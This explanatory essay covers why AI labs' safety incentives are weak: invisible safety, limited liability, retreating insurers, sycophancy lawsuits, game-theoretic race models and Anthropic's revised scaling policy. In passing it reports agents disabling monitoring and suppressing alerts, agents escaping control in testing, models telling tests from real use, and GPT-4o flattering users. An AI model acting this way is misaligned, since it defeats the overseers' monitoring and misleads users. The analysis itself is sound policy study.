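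Labs differ in how much they protect people who don't use their products. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with requests for help in planning violent attacks. Only two consistently refused, one of them Anthropic's Claude, according to The New Republic (2026). Evidently, companies can sell a chatbot whether or not it consistently refuses such requests.

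### Safety that buyers cannot see

A lab that works on faults its buyers can't detect may earn nothing for the effort. Suppose two labs charge $40 for the same job, and one spends $3 of that looking for hidden faults. If buyers can't tell the difference, the careful lab can't charge more, so it earns $3 less. It can advertise its work, but a careless lab can make the same claim.

Specialists also have trouble telling whether a model is safe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that pre-release testing had become less reliable because more models can distinguish tests from real use or exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore release a model in good faith without having detected a dangerous ability.

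Buyers know even less about what happens inside a lab. They don't see how well it guards its weights or how closely it supervises its own agents. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI told the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had identified these incidents itself, and most of its customers would have had no way to discover them.

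Bonta has also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press. His office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated and has published technical and independent reports. A business comparing two suppliers has little chance of getting a satisfactory account of such problems if a state with a subpoena cannot get one.

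The number 80 isn't evidence that OpenAI is more careless than its rivals, because a lab that looks harder for such incidents, or reports more of them, will appear worse than one that stays quiet. Customers who punished OpenAI for the number alone would give every lab a reason to disclose less.

### Losses larger than the company

Shareholders have *limited liability*. They can lose the value of their shares, but people harmed by the company generally can't take the shareholders' houses or savings. Once a loss has used up everything the company has, any further loss costs the owners nothing.

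Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's work has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm, and that a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance to 0.05%. The safeguard's expected annual benefit to anyone is then 0.05% of what they stand to lose.

| Who stands to lose | Largest possible loss | Expected yearly gain from the safeguard | Is it worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
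| Society | $10 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |
| A firm that can lose at most $100 billion | $100 billion | $0.05 billion | No |
| A firm worth $1.75 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $0.875 billion | No |

The safeguard is worth buying for society as a whole, because its benefits are five times its cost. But the smaller firm recovers only five cents of each dollar it spends on the safeguard. The larger firm comes much closer to breaking even, but still loses $125 million a year.

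The two firms are realistic in size. A limit of $100 billion is a little less than the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in September. The larger figure is roughly Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That morning, the company's value had briefly reached $2.01 trillion, at which the safeguard would barely have paid for itself.

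A very valuable lab can still have a financial reason to prevent catastrophes, despite this gap. In this example, only the larger firm would buy a safeguard that cost $500 million. Neither firm would buy one that cost between $875 million and $5 billion a year, even though it would be worth the price to society.

The calculation leaves out some reasons for a firm to be careful. Its executives would have to live in the damaged world too, and shareholders who own other companies would also lose money on those. The calculation may also overstate the firm's loss, because the firm might keep much of its value if nobody could prove that its model had caused the disaster.

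### Why insurance does not close the gap

Insurance can give a company a reason to protect outsiders. A post by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, illustrates this with house fires. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors, but doesn't receive their share of the benefit. An insurer that covers most of the neighborhood has more reason to get the work done, because it would then pay fewer claims across all the houses. An insurer liable for the damage a lab causes could likewise inspect the lab and charge it more if its testing is careless.

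This works only if somebody will sell the insurance. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its existing insurance may not be enough and that it might be unable to get cover for some AI risks "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers' behavior suggests the warning is more than a legal precaution.

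The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in October 2025. That would cover 0.003% of the $10 trillion disaster in the example. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims instead. This would help pay for ordinary lawsuits, but it would remove an outside insurer with a reason to check the lab's work.

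Insurers have also been withdrawing coverage for other businesses' AI risks. State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

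These exclusions may improve product safety a little, because a business that has to pay for its own AI accidents has more reason to demand a reliable model or avoid using AI. But a third party harmed by that business is worse off, because a small company without insurance may be unable to pay compensation.

New insurance policies written for AI may fill part of this gap. Bloomberg Law's examples of severe but insurable risks are an agent that makes unauthorized transactions and a robot that injures workers. But some of the new policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude systems whose decisions the customer can't explain, which could rule out most modern AI.

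### Products that please and harm

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger, doubts and impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

When training this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new score probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

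The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could block the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and later promised to let behavior problems block a release even when users' reactions looked good.

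OpenAI corrected its product's embarrassing flattery within days, with no regulator involved. But the episode also shows how a company can make a product worse by giving people more of what they approve of. Subtler flattery might have passed the same tests and stayed in the product.

Several families claim that this is what happened. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, blaming GPT-4o's humanlike manner and sycophancy (Fortune, 2025). His conversations with ChatGPT had begun in September 2024, seven months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. If his parents are right, GPT-4o's problems went well beyond that update.

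Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs claimed that the company had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026).

State governments have made similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14. The eight states accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to hold users' attention and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) noted that no court has established these allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue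 to improve it.

OpenAI's own account supports a narrower conclusion than the lawsuits do. It shows that user approval influenced both the training and the decision to release, but not that the company set out to make anyone dependent. The incentive to hold people's attention may grow as OpenAI sells more ads, since more time spent in the chatbot gives it more ad space to sell. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over this concern in February 2026, according to The New Republic.

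Anthropic depends less on consumers, but it still has a reason to want enthusiastic individual users. It told investors that people who use Claude on their own often promote it at work. According to The New Republic, the company also said that the effects of AI on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" are "not yet fully understood".

### What reputation and lawsuits can deter

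Companies have reasons to avoid harming people who are not their customers, because victims can sue and bad publicity can drive customers away. A very valuable lab has a lot to lose from both. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would halve a 1% yearly chance of $300 billion in harm. If courts would make the lab pay for all the harm, a lab worth $1.75 trillion would gain an expected $1.5 billion from the safeguard, as much as society would, and should buy it without being told to.

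Some evidence suggests that this pressure works. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said it would isolate its tests better, strengthen its controls on agents and invest significantly more in stopping misbehavior quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI made these commitments months before California sued. Meta's costly settlement over social media and teenagers is a further warning, since several claims against OpenAI closely resemble those against Meta.

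California's suit against OpenAI tests how far the law applies when the victim is an outsider. Bonta sued on November 16, 2026, calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleged, the company had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety. It also claims that the unsafe testing was a *public nuisance*, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a challenge that every major lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

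California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation and has named two OpenAI entities as defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalty would total $400,000, about what OpenAI took in every five minutes in the third quarter. If the court instead counted each misled user as a separate violation, a million misled users would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

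The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits may be hard to find, because the company as a whole is losing money and nobody paid for the test. Proposals in Congress to widen developers' liability have not become law.

Lawsuits are also slow. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and more than two years later the courts are still organizing the cases about it. A manager deciding whether to delay a release by a month knows the delay will lose sales, while a judgment over harm from the release may come years later or not at all.

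Reputation has a different weakness as a safety incentive, because labs share part of it. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had not caused it, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless lab's accident can therefore hurt careful labs too, and the careless lab bears only part of the damage. Each lab has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but less reward for being careful when they are not.

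Lawsuits and reputational damage deter harm best when it has an identifiable victim, can be traced to one company and costs less than that company can pay. A break-in at another business, a leak of private records and an agent's unauthorized purchases fit this description fairly well. Deaths involving a chatbot fit it less well, because the families have to show that the product was a cause and the company can point to other causes. Small harms spread over millions of users, such as a gradual loss of judgment, may never lead to a lawsuit.

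If a catastrophe causes more damage than a company is worth, the threat of a larger judgment adds no deterrent, because the owners have nothing more to lose. An injunction, a court order to act or stop acting, doesn't have this limit, because it could require safeguards before an accident regardless of how much the company could pay afterward. California wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The eight other states have asked for restrictions on developing models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

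## Why does a race to be first weaken the incentive to be careful?

Competition becomes a *race* when arriving first earns much more than arriving second. A lab worth more than a trillion dollars could lose all its value in a catastrophe, which should by itself make it careful. Rivals weaken that incentive, because if the lab slows down, a competitor may cause the same catastrophe anyway or collect the reward for arriving first.

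### A race between two companies

Two companies are trying to build a system that will be worth 100 to whichever finishes first. If either causes a catastrophe, both end up with nothing. Each can be careful or fast:

- If both are careful, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and each has an even chance of winning. Each expects 98% of 50, or 49.
- If one is fast, the risk is 10% and the fast company wins 80% of the time. It expects 90% of 80, or 72, and its careful rival expects 90% of 20, or 18.
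- If both are fast, the risk is 20% and the odds are even again. Each expects 80% of 50, or 40.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful company expects | 49 | 18 |
| A fast company expects | 72 | 40 |

A company does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose speed and get 40 each, when being careful would have given them 49 each at a tenth of the risk. This happens even though neither company is reckless or mistaken about the danger. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both would gain from an agreement to be careful but each would gain even more by breaking it.

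The result depends on how dangerous speed is. Against a careful rival, a fast company's expected winnings are 80 multiplied by the chance that nothing goes wrong. That is more than the 49 it would expect from being careful as long as the risk of catastrophe is below about 39%. A company that cared only about its expected winnings would accept any risk below that level to get ahead.

Even when the risk is above 39%, companies won't necessarily be careful. Suppose one fast company created a 45% risk and two created a 60% risk. A careful company's expected payoff would be 49 against a careful rival and 11 against a fast one, while a fast company's would be 44 and 20. Each company should then do whatever it thinks the other will do, a situation that game theorists call a stag hunt. With these numbers, being careful has the higher expected payoff only if a company is at least 64% sure that its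 rival will be careful too.

The payoffs cover only what the companies stand to lose. Counting harm to everyone else would make the race look worse for society, but it would not change either company's choice.

### Leads, enmity and information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster.

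Teams also feel some *enmity* toward each other. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's skill, the most skilled team wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows:

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

At maximum enmity, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. A team that leads by 1 takes no risk. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level a team chooses for a given lead.

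The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with full enmity whose skill lies anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, and more surprisingly, more information about the teams' capabilities usually does too. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a specific reason to cut safety precautions. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's can't tell whether cutting precautions would change who wins, and for them the average gain isn't worth the risk.

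These teams choose once and cannot react to each other. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, described how companies react to each other over time. When one company spends less on safety and improves its expected place in the race, its rivals' expected places get worse, so they cut their own safety spending to recover. This could continue until winning is barely worth anything to the winner.

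Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make cooperation easier. Both companies gain a lot from mutual caution (49 in the two-company example), a company loses little when its rival breaks the agreement (18), it gains little by breaking the agreement itself (72), and a race is bad for both (40). The fifth condition is trust, which had to reach 64% in the more dangerous version of the example. Companies can improve some of these conditions without any change in the technology, for instance by letting outsiders check what they are doing.

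### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and both the pace of development and the risk rise.

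They also found that above a critical number of companies, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the companies, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe will hit a company whether or not it takes part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

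A small change to the two-company example reproduces this. Suppose each company loses 100 in a catastrophe, instead of ending up with nothing. The risk of catastrophe is 40% if both companies race and 35% if only one does. When both race, each expects −10, which is 60% of 50 minus 40% of 100. A company that drops out while its rival keeps racing expects −35, which is 35% of −100. Both would prefer that neither raced, since they would then stay at zero, but a company that quits alone is worse off than if it had kept racing.

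An executive can therefore believe that AI may well be a disaster, say so in public and keep building it without contradicting themselves. But an executive who thought the danger was exaggerated would keep building too, so a lab's decision to build is very weak evidence of whether its warnings are sincere.

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of companies. With few companies, extra resources can reduce the risk, because some go to safety. Above a critical number of companies, extra resources increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore slow a race between two or three companies but make it more dangerous.

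### When rivals can slow down together

Labs can watch each other and change course, which makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them.

In the model, two companies each choose how fast to advance at every moment, from stopping completely to moving at top speed. A *safety threshold*, the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle, rises at a steady rate that is slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits.

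The companies *race* if both always go flat out. They *pace* if they advance only as fast as the safety threshold, with the leader letting the follower catch up. Which of these can last depends on four quantities:

- *g* is the speed of the safety threshold as a fraction of top speed.
- α is the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability.
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows.
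- λ is the danger of racing, summarized as a single rate.

Pacing can last if λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Racing can last if λ ≤ (1 − *g*)α.

If *g* is one half, α is 2 and β is 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. When the danger is below 0.5, pacing is unstable because each company would rather race. When it is above 1, permanent racing is unstable because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between the limits, both patterns are stable, as in the stag hunt, and both companies prefer pacing. This middle range is wider when a rival's progress reduces a company's profit more.

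Fudenberg and Koh worked through a case in the middle range, with the danger at 0.9 and one company slightly ahead. When racing at once is worth $100 million to the leader, slowing down is worth about $107 million by their formulas if the rival catches up and then slows down too, but only $98.5 million if the rival catches up and keeps racing. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do, though the difference is only a few percent either way.

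Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and labs are more patient. But if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader races forever, because a pause wouldn't remove the danger from its existing models and safety research would take too long to catch up for the wait to be worthwhile. On this account, an agreement to pace is easier to reach before the labs' capabilities far exceed what they can make safe.

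Secrecy makes pacing harder because labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn of a burst of progress late. If the safety threshold moves at half of top speed and models stay hidden for six months, a cheating company can build a lead equal to three months of work at top speed before anyone notices. In the middle range, pacing therefore fails if the delay is long enough, provided the danger is limited even far above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking progress inside the labs.

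This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increased the danger. In their model, though, teams learn only about skill and then choose their level of safety once, so they can't react to what a rival does. Knowing a rival's strength tempts a company to cut corners, but a company that can see how its rival behaves can be careful when the rival is. A lab that let evaluators confirm its speed without publishing exactly how capable its models are might get more of the benefit of sharing information and less of the harm.

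Trust can matter as much as monitoring. In an earlier model from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), a company that stops racing can't restart, and each of the two companies is unsure whether the other is rational. When trust is low, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster, but when it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

Both papers include only two companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the companies also know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real labs disagree about how dangerous their models are, and a lab that wants to go faster can persuade itself that the threshold is higher than its rivals think.

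### Racing compared with a common rule

A *common rule* binds every competitor at once, so none loses its place by obeying it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimated how much slower and safer development would be under such a rule. Gan modeled the period between the arrival of an AI that automates machine learning engineering and the arrival of one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

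In one model of the race, three labs each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months, and safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that goes slowly is better prepared when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. One lab wins a commercial prize equal to half of the industry's total value, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

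| Three labs, each with 5% of computing power on safety | Share on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No common rule, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

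The figures for racing are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. Gan then set the pull of the prize to the level that would make labs choose that share. The figures for the common rule are results that depend on these assumptions.

After 69 months of doubling, a lab has almost 2,900 times as much computing power as it started with. Research can therefore continue even at a 0.06% share, which is more computing power than the lab originally had in total.

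Gan's explanation for the gap rests on how each lab values a month of delay. Adding up the danger in every month gives a total called the cumulative hazard. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers that total by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab wants 8.3 points, 33 times as much:

- 0.25 points make up for getting its money a month later. Labs under a common rule want this too.
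- 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger that it adds.
- 7.5 points make up for its worse odds of winning the prize.

In Gan's calculation, the prize matters much more than the externality, but the two reinforce each other. Removing the prize's reward for speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan does it before removing the externality, and 39% if Gan does it after, for an average of 65%.

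More safety work lowers the risk, but racing labs offset part of that benefit by doing more capability research. If every lab puts 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their capability research to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. Under a common rule, the same safety share lowers the risk to 4.1%.

Many people think 75% is far too high an estimate of the risk from racing. If the risk is 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a gap of 21 points instead of 69. The prize then accounts for 44% of the gap on average, so the externality becomes slightly more important. There is still a case for a common rule, but the benefit is less than a third as large.

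The calculation has no solution when the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, or when racing carries a risk below about 11.8%, because no strength of prize then makes labs settle on the 50% share that Gan assumed. Labs still race in these situations. When Gan kept the strength of the prize fixed and shortened the period to a year, labs put 95% of their computing power into capability research. At very low risks, impatience and the externality push them past 50% even without a prize.

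These situations are plausible. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5% to 10%, and the risk during a full-speed race should be higher. The safest use of the model is to compare situations, such as two labs (a 53% risk) with three (75%) or four (81%), rather than to forecast the risk in any of them.

### Why reputation counts for less near a threshold

A lab that expects to sell to the same customers for many years has a reason to protect its reputation. Askell and colleagues expected repeated dealings with customers and regulators to encourage care, but warned that this effect would weaken if progress became sudden or very rapid, because development would then be more like a game that companies play only once.

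Suppose a lab's good reputation adds $4 billion a year to its profit. By cutting corners, the lab could raise its chance of winning a $200 billion prize by ten percentage points, an expected gain of $20 billion, but it would lose that reputation. If the decisive capability threshold is ten years away, the lab would give up $40 billion to gain $20 billion, so being careful is more profitable. If the threshold is two years away, it would give up only $8 billion. Cutting corners becomes more profitable once less than about five years remain, even if the lab's character and customers stay the same.

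Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found the same pattern in a simulated population of companies that copy whichever strategy earns most. Each round brings 4 in sales, and the final prize is worth 10,000. Companies that ignore safety work one and a half times as fast, but risk losing everything to a setback.

If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, 25 times as much as sales. Unsafe companies then take over unless the chance of a setback exceeds about 78%, even though the companies would all do better if they were all safe once that chance exceeds 33%. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize adds only 0.01 a round, so sales matter more, and safe companies usually do better as long as unsafe ones face enough risk of a setback or of getting caught.

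In repeated games, players can often sustain cooperation by copying their rival's last move. In an AI race, that means being careful if the rival was just careful and fast if it was just fast. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) showed that this strategy doesn't sustain cooperation in a short race. A company that cuts corners against a careful rival wins the prize, and the threat of retaliation does little to deter it when few rounds remain.

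The argument assumes that a good reputation becomes much less valuable once a company crosses the threshold. But reputation still matters if the winner has to sell to companies and governments that can refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic also need money from customers and investors to reach the threshold, so a scandal shortly beforehand could put them out of the race. Still, concern for reputation mainly protects the kinds of safety that customers notice.

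Gan's payoffs leave out revenue from customers, even though racing labs use 45% of their computing power to serve them. Including that revenue could slow the race, because labs would have a reason to keep more computing power for sales. It could also speed the race up, because customers go to whichever lab has the best model.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, companies earn all their profit from current business, with no final prize, yet they still race when the level of danger is low. A decisive threshold strengthens the incentive to race, but the model suggests that companies may race without one if customers pay more for the better model.

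### What happens if one company slows down alone?

In the original two-company example, if one company slows down while its rival keeps going fast, the risk falls from 20% to 10%, but the slower company's expected winnings fall from 40 to 18.

Real companies can choose among many speeds, so a rival may respond to a competitor's caution by slowing a little. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who are the most hopeful about this, argue that if one company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because a company can revise most of its safety commitments whenever it likes. A rival that expects the company to drop its commitment when the race gets close has less reason to slow down.

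Gan found a weaker response. When only one of the three labs adopts the research share set by the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. Each of those two now has almost an even chance of winning and slightly less to gain from going faster. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

If one lab holds back slightly, the size of the prize determines whether its rivals slow down or speed up. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab would be worth without it, and speed up if it is less. With four labs, the threshold is eight times that value. Gan's main case is exactly at the threshold, so a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it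 doesn't change how fast the labs race.

There is less evidence from people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a simplified race. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. If labs behave similarly, restraint by the leader should do more good than restraint by a lab that is behind, since it sets an example and lets the others catch up. But labs may behave differently because, unlike the volunteers, they have investors and employees who have spent years on a model.

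These results suggest that one lab's restraint can lower the risk even if no other lab follows it. Whether the lab also benefits depends on how its rivals respond, which it has to guess in advance.

### Is the prize really so large?

The dilemma depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. In the two-company example, the winner took everything. If the winner instead got 60 and the loser 40, a fast company would expect 50.4 against a careful rival, only slightly more than the 49 it would expect from being careful. With a split of 55 to 45, being careful would be better whatever the rival did, so the dilemma would disappear without any regulation or goodwill.

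Askell and colleagues acknowledged that arriving late often has advantages, such as learning from the leader's research and mistakes. AI development may also be a continuing struggle to stay ahead, with no finish line. Businesses already buy from several labs at once, which suggests that today's market is closer to a split than to winner-take-all. When Gan halved the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, the risk from racing fell from 75% to 49%, which is still very high. And a system that could do most of the research on its successor might let the winner take a much larger share of the rewards than any chatbot has.

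Another reason for doubt is that being first may earn little if rivals catch up within months. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a small lead makes the leader dangerous, because taking more care could let a rival overtake it. Both points can hold, because a short lead matters little if rivals can still compete afterward but a great deal if being a few weeks ahead at the decisive moment settles who wins.

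Gan calculated that if labs published every finding immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. But actual open releases come late, leave out some research, and also help foreign rivals.

The companies may also fear catastrophe more than the example assumes. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 instead of zero, speed stops being worthwhile against a careful rival at a risk of 18% instead of 39%. If it counts as a loss of 900, the threshold falls to 5%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, similarly argues that if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause becomes stable once the risk exceeds 10%. It notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. But a company can't lose more than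 it owns, so a loss this large has to come from the people in charge caring about their own lives and everybody else's, rather than from the profit motive.

Finally, careful companies may not be slower. Retraining made OpenAI's InstructGPT better behaved and more useful, and a lab that can trust its agents can give them more work. Askell and colleagues' argument can still hold if safety work adds some speed, as long as other spending would add more. Han and colleagues also found that careful companies could speed each other up, for example by sharing staff and knowledge.

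In the two-company example, if cutting corners gave no advantage in speed, it would lower a company's expected payoff against a careful rival from 49 to 45. But raising the company's odds of winning from 50% to just 55% would make the extra risk worthwhile. A lab could therefore get most of its speed from good safety work and still be tempted to skip the last month of testing.

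## Have companies kept their safety commitments when these became costly?

The models of a race predict that a lab will drop a costly safety promise if its rivals haven't made the same one. Anthropic's promise to pause is the best test of that prediction so far. The promise was unusually strict, Anthropic has published its revisions, and the employee who led those revisions has explained at length why he wanted them.

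### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI safety levels", based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Higher levels required tighter security and tighter limits on use. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build models before it could meet the requirements for them.

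The details left little room to pass a threshold by accident. Anthropic would test for the next level every three months and whenever a model's effective computing power (computation adjusted for better methods) rose fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin. If a model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", which mattered because a company probably won't pause if it can't afford to.

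Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global disaster, but even then it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

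Anthropic weakened the promise in stages. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the first major revision, kept the pause but added an exception. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, and this seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. This exception, also in a footnote, came close to reversing the 2023 footnote.

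In the same revision, Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold margin and moved the regular tests from every three months to every six, saying the shorter deadline had left too little time for better testing. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below.

Then in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that level 3 security had to stop, leaving out its own more sophisticated employees. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from the time, reported that Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger level 3 protections that same month. Anthropic's stated reason for the change was that the dangers at this level came mostly from people tricking the model rather than stealing it.

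Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the pace of 2018 to 2024.

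- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

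Neither promise applies in a close race against one careless rival, which is the case that the race models find most dangerous.

In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to keep a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. For highly capable models, it must also get an outside review if it redacts too much of the public report for readers to judge the conclusions. By July 8, 2026, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy.

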